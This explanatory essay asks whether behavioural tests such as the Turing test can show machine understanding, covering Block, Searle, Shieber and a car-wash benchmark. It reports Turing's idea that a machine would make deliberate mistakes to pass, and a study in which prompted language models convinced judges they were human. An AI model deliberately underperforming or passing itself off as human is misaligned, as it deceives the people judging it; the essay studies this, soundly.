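# Can Behavioural Tests Show That a Machine Understands? Evidence, Attention and Distraction

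## What do people mean by a machine's understanding, and what does a behavioural test measure?

A behavioural test judges a system by what it says or does, not by how it works inside. The most famous is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and must say which is the person. A test can also be a single question. In February 2026 people shared one such question on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Wunderlich put it to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. The model chose "drive" and gave as its reason "You need the car at the car wash to wash it". This answer picks the right option and names the one fact that decides the matter. Does GPT-5 then understand errands, or cars, or at least this errand?

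The rest of the test makes it harder to say yes. Wunderlich ran it for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway, and asked each model the question ten times. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times; in the other three runs it wrote about fuel efficiency and chose "walk". Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, had chosen "drive" in an earlier single run, but for a strange reason. It argued that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving. In all ten repeats it gave much the same argument but concluded "walk". Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose "drive". Few people would conclude that the other 28.5% don't know what a car wash is for.

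This experiment comes from a company's blog and tests one question, and the argument here does not depend on its ranking. The individual answers are enough to show the difficulty. Someone can give the right answer for a good reason or an absurd one, or give it in only seven attempts out of ten, and a person who plainly knows better can still get it wrong.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. For example, a model of English should rate "salt and pepper" as more probable than "salt and computer" (Trott, *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*). Current models do this with a neural network, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by making the network predict an enormous body of written text. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions.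 To answer a question, the program picks a probable next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice normally involves some chance, so the same model can give both answers to the same question. This description doesn't settle whether the model understands anything, because good prediction might rest on memorised phrases or on something more like a working picture of cars and car washes.

### Is good performance the thing itself, or a sign of it?

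In *Machine understanding*, a review by researchers from psychology, philosophy and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the dispute about machines comes from an ambiguity. People point to a high score and conclude that the machine understands, without saying whether the score *constitutes* understanding or is only *evidence* of it. Scoring more goals than the other team constitutes winning a football match, whereas a high temperature is only evidence of infection, since a patient can have either one without the other.

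Which of these a test score resembles depends on what understanding is, and Chen and colleagues sort the answers into two main families.

On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to perform well across a suitable range of tasks about it, such as predicting it, solving problems about it, and working out what would have happened if things had been different. Trott calls a rough version of this the duck test (if it quacks like a duck, it probably is one) and leans towards it because he thinks a scientific claim should be testable. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a more exact version, in which an agent understands a subject if its answers across a stated scope of questions would earn a passing grade and none of them is ridiculous. The agent may get some answers wrong or admit that it does not know. A tester has to sample from the scope, since any interesting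 scope contains too many questions to ask, often infinitely many. According to *Understanding Understanding*, the tester can ask fewer questions if the answers come with explanations, because an explained answer in effect also answers many similar questions.

So even here a score measures only part of the ability, which also covers questions the tester never asked.

On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal representation or procedure for it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it models, and supports reliable prediction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a language model has an internal feature that links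 the many ways one thing can appear in text. At the second, it connects features to represent facts about the world and tracks changes in those facts. At the highest, it uses a compact procedure that links facts instead of relying on memorised ones.

People who want to look inside machines disagree about whether machines understand. Freeborn argues that present systems often do have understanding in his sense, although it falls short of the scientific ideal, and *Mechanistic Indicators* finds it increasingly hard to defend the picture of language models as mere imitators. On a model-based account, however, any test score is at most indirect evidence of understanding.

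### Two machines that predict falling distances

Chen and colleagues use two imaginary systems to show why the choice matters. Each predicts how far a dropped object will fall in a given number of seconds.

LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations: so many metres after one second, so many after two. It finds the row and returns the distance. EQUATION has no table. It computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

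where d is the distance, t is the time, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds that comes to 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so a real object will have fallen a little less far than EQUATION predicts, whereas real observations have the effect of the air built in. On the same assessment LOOK-UP returns the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

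Two invented scientists disagree about which machine understands more. Dr Benchmark thinks the score constitutes understanding, wholly or in part, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence and looks inside the machines. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance (double the time and the object falls four times as far), while LOOK-UP contains a list of numbers in which that relation is at best implicit. Dr Decode therefore ranks EQUATION higher despite its lower score. Both scientists know the same facts, and more runs of the same assessment would not resolve their disagreement.

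Someone who holds an ability-based account need not agree with Dr Benchmark. Suppose the table has rows only for whole seconds and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing because it has no matching row. If the suitable range of tasks includes times that nobody entered in the table, EQUATION also comes out ahead on the ability-based account. Chen and colleagues point out that AI researchers do in practice care about this sort of generalisation. So the two accounts rank the machines differently on the original assessment but may agree on a wider one. The ability-based ranking depends heavily on which tasks count as suitable, and a defender of LOOK-UP can always add rows. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds whole conversations by finding each reply in a stored list.

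Each account has its own problem. Anyone who favours the model-based account has to say which internal properties count and then find them, using techniques that are not very reliable. Chen and colleagues describe a language model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, inside which researchers detected the state of the board. They also describe a system that predicted taxi routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Having the right internal properties may not be enough either. Most people would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if that person keeps misapplying it, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain.

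Defenders of the ability-based view have to infer an ability from observed successes. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? The car-wash answer raises the same question. Chen and colleagues recommend stating both the system and the target in any claim of the form "S understands T". A claim that GPT-5 understands this one errand needs far less support than a claim that it understands everyday life.

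### Requirements about history and experience

Someone could also add a further condition to either account, such as one about the machine's history. For example, an AI therapist might come to know a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Conversations with another person, Alex B., would have left it in exactly the same internal state, but it has never met Alex B. Anyone who says it understands Alex but not Alex B. is giving weight to its history, because its internal state and abilities are the same in both cases.

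The other condition concerns experience. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she knows how to use the word.

These conditions give less clear results for the falling objects. If LOOK-UP's rows came from real drops, it has a direct connection to real falling objects, which might support a claim that it understands something narrow, though hardly gravity. Chen and colleagues do not say where EQUATION came from. The experience condition does not distinguish the two systems. Behavioural tests are also weakest on these conditions, because two systems could give identical answers to everything and still differ in their pasts or in whether they experience anything.

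### What a right answer is worth as evidence

Interpreting a test result requires distinguishing competence from performance. *Competence* is a system's underlying capacity, and *performance* is what the system does on a particular occasion, under that occasion's conditions. Performance can fall short of competence, as it presumably did for many of the people who chose "walk". In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) claim the same for language models and attribute the models' failures on such questions to "elicitation, not competence".

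Performance can also exceed competence, typically through a *shortcut*, a way of getting right answers on a test without the capacity the test is meant to measure. The traditional example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof by picking up cues that the people around him gave unconsciously. Trott reports a modern case in which BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on questions about what follows from a piece of text because certain words in the questions gave the answers away. When researchers removed those clues, BERT did no better than chance.

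The car-wash question may now have a shortcut too. On a later page, Opper recorded an answer from Sonar Pro, another Perplexity model, which recommended taking the car and mentioned in its explanation the published car-wash test and the mistake that models make on it. A model that has seen the published answer may still understand the question, but answering correctly no longer shows whether it does.

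How far should a given result move somebody who is undecided? Statisticians use the *likelihood ratio*:

P(result | understands) / P(result | does not understand)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". The top line is the probability of the result if the system understands, and the bottom line is its probability if the system does not. One's odds after seeing the result should be one's earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one in favour of understanding. A ratio below 1 counts against understanding, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged because the result was equally likely either way.

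Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about the car wash in *The Model Says Walk*, without using the formula. We would expect "drive" from a model that takes into account that the car has to be there, and equally from one that habitually recommends the car whenever the choice is between walking and driving. The right answer therefore has a ratio of about 1 between these two kinds of model. To distinguish them, Li and colleagues ask a companion question in which the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, so the car can stay at home. The first kind of model should switch to "walk", while the second will still recommend the car.

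They built 100 pairs of this kind on many everyday subjects and had human raters check that the small edit in each pair reversed the better choice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the versions in which the hidden requirement applied, the best of the ten models. When the requirement was removed, the model still acted as though it applied in 18% of trials, compared with about 10% for the raters, and it ranked fourth on the paired score. The pairs are still behavioural tests, and they detect only one of the ways a model can be right by habit.

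Suppose that either LOOK-UP or EQUATION is behind a curtain, and that Dr Decode, who thinks that only EQUATION understands, sees a correct answer to an input chosen at random from the assessment. The formula gives a ratio of 0.76 / 0.83, or about 0.92, so the correct answer counts slightly *against* understanding. A wrong answer gives 0.24 / 0.17, or about 1.4, and counts in favour. A correct answer for 2.5 seconds would show that the hidden system is EQUATION, since LOOK-UP cannot produce one. How strongly a correct answer counts as evidence therefore depends on which question it answers and on what else could have produced it.

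The denominator of the ratio is the probability that a machine that does not understand would give the answer. In real cases nobody knows it this exactly, because "does not understand" covers a lucky guesser, a model with a fixed habit and a machine with the answer sheet, and each would give a particular answer with a different probability. Most arguments about impressive machine answers are about how high this probability is.

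### Three versions of the distraction objection

Attention matters because it changes how probable a result is. People often object that an answer given under distraction should not count, but this objection has at least three versions, which differ in who was distracted and in whether they discount a success or excuse a failure. The versions are worth keeping separate because someone who switches between them as convenient can dismiss any result.

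The inattentive judge objection is that people who find a program's conversation convincing were not reading closely. Suppose a manager skims a job application between meetings, sees the right terms in roughly the right places, and concludes that the applicant knows the field. A slow reading would have shown that the second paragraph contradicts the first. According to the objection, the application passed because the manager skimmed it, and one written with no understanding would have passed too.

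A man watching football hears his wife's voice and says "yes, dear" without listening. She had asked whether he wanted tea, so the reply fits, and a careful judge would find no fault with it. But he answered out of habit, so on this view his success should not count as understanding what she said. The corresponding suspicion about a language model is that it produces all its answers this way, including the long ones.

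**The distracted answerer.** A student who knows the material sits an exam next to roadworks, misreads two questions and fails. Here the objection favours the student, because somebody who understood the subject might well have failed in that room too. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what the student knows. Wunderlich describes the 10,000 people in the car-wash survey as having had two buttons and no time to think, so the same objection could defend those who pressed "walk".

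## Could conversation alone ever prove that a machine understands?

Luck or habit can easily affect the answer to a single question about a car wash. They matter less in a conversation, because the judge can follow up any answer and change the subject without warning. People proposed using conversation to tell a mind from a machine long before anyone had built a computer.

### Descartes's language test

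Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as closely as possible. He thought two tests would still expose them, the first of which was language. He could easily conceive of a machine that uttered words, even words that suited what someone did to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out that it is hurt when touched in another. But he could not conceive of one that varied its words to reply aptly to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest person can.

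Descartes's second test is action in general. He expected that a machine might do some things better than people do but would fail at others. He argued that reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. A modern translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* renders this phrase as "for all practical purposes impossible".

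To pass Descartes's test, a machine must give a fitting reply to a remark that nobody could have prepared for. Producing words is not enough, since magpies and parrots utter words without showing that they understand them. People born deaf and unable to speak, by contrast, invent signs to make themselves understood.

Descartes was sure that every machine would fail a test of conversation, so he never had to say what he would conclude if one passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, if he also believed that only a thinking thing could pass, he would have had to count a pass as evidence that machines can think.

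### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

Three centuries later, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, expected machines to do well at conversation. He began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The Turing test grew out of this game.

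Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?". Answering that question directly requires definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions followed common usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd. The game also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, since the interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players.

The interrogator may ask about anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. A machine may therefore have to perform below its best to pass. Turing also accepted that a machine might fail even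 though it does something that deserves to be called thinking, but he wanted success to count as evidence of thinking.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. His argument doesn't make this figure the threshold for thinking, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark.

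### How do we know that other people think?

The most important objection here is what Turing calls the argument from consciousness. He takes it from a 1949 lecture by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. On this view, producing the right words is by itself no evidence that a machine understands.

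Turing replies that this objection, in its extreme form, would also rule out knowing that other people think. If the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Instead of arguing about this, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing sees no good reason to refuse the machine the same treatment.

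He then points out that examiners already use a version of his test. In an oral examination, they question a candidate to find out whether he understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines examining a machine on a sonnet it has written, which opens with Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's genial Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine answers that people who say "a winter's day" mean a typical one. Turing doubts that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this.

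The comparison with other people is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can learn nothing from behaviour, but it does not show that we can learn as much from a machine's behaviour as from a person's. I know that my own conversation comes with thought, and that other people have brains much like mine and learned to speak in much the same way. When I judge a machine by its conversation, I don't have this evidence of similarity.

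Jefferson spoke of signals that an "easy contrivance" could produce, and Turing took him to mean devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet. A single recording would be useless once the examiner asked a follow-up question, such as one about Mr Pickwick. But suppose someone had made a recording for every possible follow-up question.

### Block's look-up machine

Block describes roughly this machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He writes about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, but the argument applies equally to understanding.

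Before attacking the conversation test, Block makes it as strong as he can. Human judges are unreliable. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, fooled some of its users, while a sharp judge might reject an intelligent machine because of its style. So Block removes the judge and supposes that somebody has defined what makes a reply sensible. He then attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Since this version of the test has no judge, nobody can dismiss his argument by blaming an inattentive one.

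The argument goes like this:

1. Choose a length for the conversation, such as an hour. A typist can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A large and clever team with a very big grant goes through them and lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine how a particular person would answer. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
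3. The team stores the list in a simple machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
4. The person types another remark. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

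Block's look-up machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, so it has the capacity that supposedly makes something intelligent, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance, as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block concludes that sensible replies are not sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

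To avoid prejudice against machines whose insides differ from ours, Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films as we do but whose minds work on different principles. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to the look-up machine because it does so little with what it receives. He also thinks that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then showed would be its own rather than theirs.

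He also gives an example involving a person, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the two are really playing each other. Once we learn this, we stop treating his moves as evidence that he is good at chess, even though the moves are as good as ever.

The look-up machine is a difficult case for an ability-based account of understanding. LOOK-UP failed on a time missing from its table of falling distances, but Block's machine has an entry for everything anyone could say within the hour. If hour-long conversation is the suitable range of tasks, then on this account the machine understands. Defenders of the account could ask for longer conversations, but the team could in principle prepare for any fixed length. Block also points out that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test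 that lasted five hundred years.

A defender might reply that people stop because of boredom, distraction, limited memory and eventually death, and without these could go on indefinitely, whereas the machine would still reach the end of its list. Block accepts that this may well be a real difference. But to state it, the defender has to separate the part of the mind that handles language from the parts responsible for memory and motivation, and then the definition is no longer purely behavioural. The student who failed an exam beside roadworks is an easier case because the examiner can repeat the exam in a quiet room, while nobody can repeat a conversation test with boredom and death removed.

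### How large would the list have to be?

A small version of the test gives an idea. Suppose the judge makes 20 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities. There are 1,000 ways to begin. After two turns there are 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, possible sequences of remarks. After 20 turns the number is

1,000^20 = (10^3)^20 = 10^60

The machine needs only one sensible reply at each point, so its replies do not add branches. Even so, 10^60 conversations are far too many to store. The Sun contains about 10^57 atoms, so storing each conversation on a single atom would require the atoms of roughly a thousand Suns.

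Real judges have many more than 1,000 remarks to choose from. Block considers a test of 100 sentences, each of which could be any of 10^15 meaningful ones (a figure he calls arbitrary). That makes 10^1500 possible conversations. If the machine stores only one reply to each remark, only the judge's 50 sentences can vary, which reduces the total to about 10^750. That is still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

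### Shieber's reply from size

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and therefore that a machine could in principle pass the test without being intelligent. But he thinks the test still works if we weaken the claim very slightly. If we ask for statistical instead of logical proof, and make modest assumptions about what is physically possible, passing can show that a machine does not work the way Block's does.

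He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another by meeting a series of unpredictable challenges that a cheat would almost certainly fail. Suppose a machine has sensible replies to only half of the remarks that a judge might make. If the judge picks 20 remarks independently and at random, the machine's chance of replying sensibly to all of them is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. A machine that does so probably has sensible replies to far more than half of the possible remarks. A long run of successes is therefore evidence about questions that nobody asked. And a machine that can reply sensibly to nearly everything in a long conversation cannot be relying on a stored list, because the list would be too large to store anywhere.

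The conversation may need to last less than a minute, since Shieber originally estimated that a memory as large as the universe would run out in that time. If English carries about one bit of information per character, a word has five characters, and the players exchange 200 words a minute, they exchange about 17 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the number grows about 100,000-fold every second. A memory a thousand times larger would cover only about 0.6 of a second more, because a thousand is about 2^10 and the extra space would hold only ten more bits of conversation.

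A very large memory is also slow, because signals take time to reach its most distant contents. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, uses this delay to shorten the estimate of how long a test a memorising machine could pass. He reports in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that the limit is a few seconds at most.

These figures hold only if the judge can say anything and makes some use of that freedom. If the machine's designers knew that the judge would choose each of the 20 remarks from the same three possibilities, they would have to prepare for only 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. An ordinary hard disk could hold the replies. A test is therefore much weaker if its questions are easy to predict, even when the conversation is long.

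The reply from size also rules out only one kind of machine that converses without understanding. Shieber claims to have defeated Block's argument, but does not claim that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. Block had already suggested a smaller machine, with a few stored conversations and a supply of tricks like ELIZA's. It would not need to converse perfectly, because people don't. They misread questions and get bored, and some ramble from the start and occasionally apologise for not listening.

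If a judge accepts "sorry, I wasn't listening" as a normal human reply, a program can use it whenever it can't produce a better answer. Each allowance for distraction is fair to people, but it also makes a machine with no understanding more likely to pass.

### What the reply leaves of Block's argument

Block replies to the objection from size that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and such a claim has to hold in every conceivable case, including machines that nobody could build. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, pointing this out would be enough to refute it, even if the critic had no better definition. Block also suggests that the machine might be physically possible in a region where matter is infinitely divisible, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

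Block seems to be right on the conceptual point, and Shieber agrees with him. Being intelligent is not the same as giving sensible replies, however many there are. Even the reply from size relies on something close to Block's view, since it is meant to show that the machine must be doing something better than looking up answers, which would hardly matter if only the answers counted.

Block's argument gives no reason to suspect that any actual machine is just a complete list of conversations. That is not a serious hypothesis about a program that talks sensibly for an hour with an unpredictable judge.

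Block tried to extend his argument to machines that have no storage problem. One works out what you would say by applying a complete theory of your psychology to whatever you have just heard. He suggested that it would simulate your thinking without doing any thinking of its own. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that this suggestion goes too far.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, makes a claim of this sort about every program. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer "no". The program could do the same because it contained information about what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers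 said that such a program literally understood the story.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is alone in a locked room. People outside pass in batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to pass back in response. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches contain a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he passes back are answers. The rules are so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

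He also receives stories and questions in English and answers those in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English stories. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running that program, or any other, is not enough for a computer to understand Chinese.

Both thought experiments involve good answers without understanding, but the rules in Searle's room, unlike those in Block's machine, do not have to be a list of conversations. They could be as compact and ingenious as any program, so calculations about memory do not affect his argument. Shieber does not try to refute it, and says that it rests on an article of faith "too woolly to argue against".

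The best-known objection to Searle's argument is the systems reply. It grants that the man does not understand Chinese but says that he is only part of a larger system that does. This system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

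This answer assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing in him does, and that is open to question. A man might follow memorised rules for rearranging symbols without knowing that they stand for the pieces and moves of chess, yet the procedure he carries out could be very good at chess. Searle could reply that being good at chess only requires producing the right moves, whereas understanding requires more than producing the right answers. But the two sides disagree precisely about whether understanding Chinese requires anything more than a suitable procedure.

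The man's own testimony raises a similar problem, because his answer depends on the language of the question. He says in English that he understands no Chinese, but if we asked him in Chinese, the rules would lead him to write that he does. Searle treats the English report as decisive, and most readers do too, because they imagine themselves as the man. Defenders of the systems reply say that this report comes from the wrong part of the system.

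Searle discusses a version of the reply in which the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He says the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it has the right program and gives the right answers, and that this reasoning begs the question. His complaint is fair, but his own description of the Chinese subsystem also assumes that it doesn't understand. The dispute shows that neither the man's ignorance nor good answers in Chinese settle whether the system understands.

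Other critics think conversation is the wrong place to look for understanding. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to real things such as hamburgers. Searle replies that the man in the room could run the robot too. Some of the symbols he receives would come from the camera, and some of those he sends out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this. Searle adds that anyone who makes this proposal has given up the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding.

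A further reply, similar to Turing's, is that Searle can know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour. Searle answers that this confuses how we know that someone understands with what we attribute to them when we say that they do. His question is about the second, and he thinks what we attribute must be more than running a program and producing the output.

Searle concedes that behaviour is evidence of a mind, but in his view knowledge of how a machine works can cancel that evidence. If a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, he says, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we should withdraw this judgement if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did.

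### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) without treating it as a definition. He regarded it as a quick probe, worth using because hardly anything could pass it without also being able to do many other things.

Daniel Dennett compares the Turing test to a test for great cities. A city counts as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things are not what makes a city great, but a city that offers them all on an ordinary day will almost certainly offer much else. A small town could cheat by hiring musicians, athletes and a cook and borrowing a painting. We would then learn nothing about the town from the test, although it would still work for cities that had not prepared for it.

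Turing's oral examination shows why conversation might be a good test of understanding. To answer four short questions about a sonnet, the machine needs to know something about metre, the weather, compliments, Dickens and Christmas, and to use the right piece of knowledge at the right moment. The examiner could have asked about tax law or toothache instead. Dennett, as quoted by Shieber, thought an unrestricted test of this kind was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". He was much less impressed by tests confined to a narrow topic, because designers can prepare for those.

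Dennett also thought that the method mattered. Block records that at a conference in 1978 Dennett raised the objection from size and favoured adding a condition to the definition requiring the machine to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the definition would then refer to what happens inside the machine.

The weak point of a quick probe is the inference from the abilities it tests to those it doesn't. With people, that inference is usually safe. Someone who can discuss a sonnet in this way can nearly always follow a story or plan a trip to the shops. We know this from long experience, but the same pattern may not hold in a machine that acquired its abilities differently. To find out, we would have to test those other abilities separately.

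### A guarantee or good evidence?

Much of this argument becomes clearer if we separate two claims. The first is that the right behaviour logically guarantees understanding, so a machine that behaved this way without understanding would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The second is that the right behaviour is good evidence of understanding.

Block's machine shows that passing a conversational test doesn't logically guarantee understanding, and its impossible size doesn't affect the argument. Searle's room shows the same if his argument works. Turing's comparison with other people can't restore the guarantee, because we have no logical guarantee that other people think either. It is not clear that Turing wanted one. Block reads him as offering a sufficient condition for intelligence, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to claim only that a machine's ability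 to converse with us gives us good grounds for thinking it intelligent.

How strongly a pass supports the claim that a machine understands depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a machine is to pass if it understands than if it doesn't. Suppose someone thinks before a test that there is a 1% chance that a machine understands, and that it would pass with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.001 if it doesn't. The ratio is 900, and a pass raises the chance of understanding to about 90%. If the questions were so predictable that a machine without understanding would pass with probability 0.3, the ratio would be only 3, and a pass would raise the chance to about 3%. Shieber and Dennett both argue that a machine without understanding is very unlikely to pass a demanding test. Shieber gives a calculation for one kind of machine without understanding, while Dennett makes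 the claim about all of them and gives no calculation.

Searle's argument, by contrast, affects the odds before the test. If he is right, a machine that only runs a program cannot understand, so those odds are zero, and multiplying them by 900 still gives zero. Someone unsure whether Searle is right cannot find out by talking to the machine for longer, because on his view a good enough program would say the same things without understanding them.

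## What have conversation tests shown, and how much depends on the judge's attention?

Defenders of the Turing test assume a judge who asks hard questions and notices bad answers, but real judges may do neither. Once language models could write fluent English, it was natural to suspect that anyone who mistook one for a person had not been reading carefully.

### GPT-2 and the skimming reader

Sarah Constantin set out this suspicion in 2019, soon after OpenAI published samples of text from GPT-2, an early language model. The samples imitated everything from science press releases to homework. They all looked normal when Constantin skimmed them, but they stopped making sense when she read them closely. In one, a scientist discovers some unicorns and names them after their "distinctive horn", but in the next sentence they have four horns.

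She concluded that OpenAI had built something that could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". She didn't consciously choose when to pay attention herself. A sample about Spanish history interested her, and she found it obviously absurd, while one about video games bored her and looked fine. She connected this with the economist Robin Hanson's view that much of what people say comes from word associations.

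Constantin seems to have been right about GPT-2. If a reader accepts sense and nonsense equally often, their approval is not evidence of understanding. But she also mentioned acquaintances who searched the samples for mistakes and found none, so careful reading was not always enough. Readers also could not ask a follow-up question about the horns.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave judges that opportunity. They released a preprint in March 2025, and PNAS published the final version in May 2026. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not change them afterwards to fit the results.

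Each judge used a split screen to exchange typed messages with two witnesses at once, knowing that one was a person and the other a machine. Both witnesses tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the judge said which witness they thought was the person, how confident they were, and why. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played four rounds as a judge and four as a witness, which produced 1,023 usable games.

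The machines were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. Each language model received instructions to take part in a Turing test and convince the judge that it was human, along with some recent news and details of the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

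The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges could not tell the two witnesses apart, the machine would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored well above that in both groups, so judges usually mistook the real person for the machine. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific judges, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but most still chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

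### Were the judges paying attention?

A score of 50% is ambiguous, because judges who guess at random would give any machine that score. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for such guessing. Judges usually spotted ELIZA, so they can't all have been guessing.

Some judges may have been guessing, but guessing pulls scores towards 50%, so it can't explain GPT-4.5's score of 73%. Suppose that some judges guessed blindly and all the others spotted ELIZA every time. The guessers would pick ELIZA as the human half the time, so ELIZA's score of 23% would mean that 46% of the judges were guessing. If the same share guessed in GPT-4.5's games, they would account for 23 of its 73 percentage points. To supply the other 50 points, the remaining 54% of judges would have to pick GPT-4.5 over the real person about 93% of the time.

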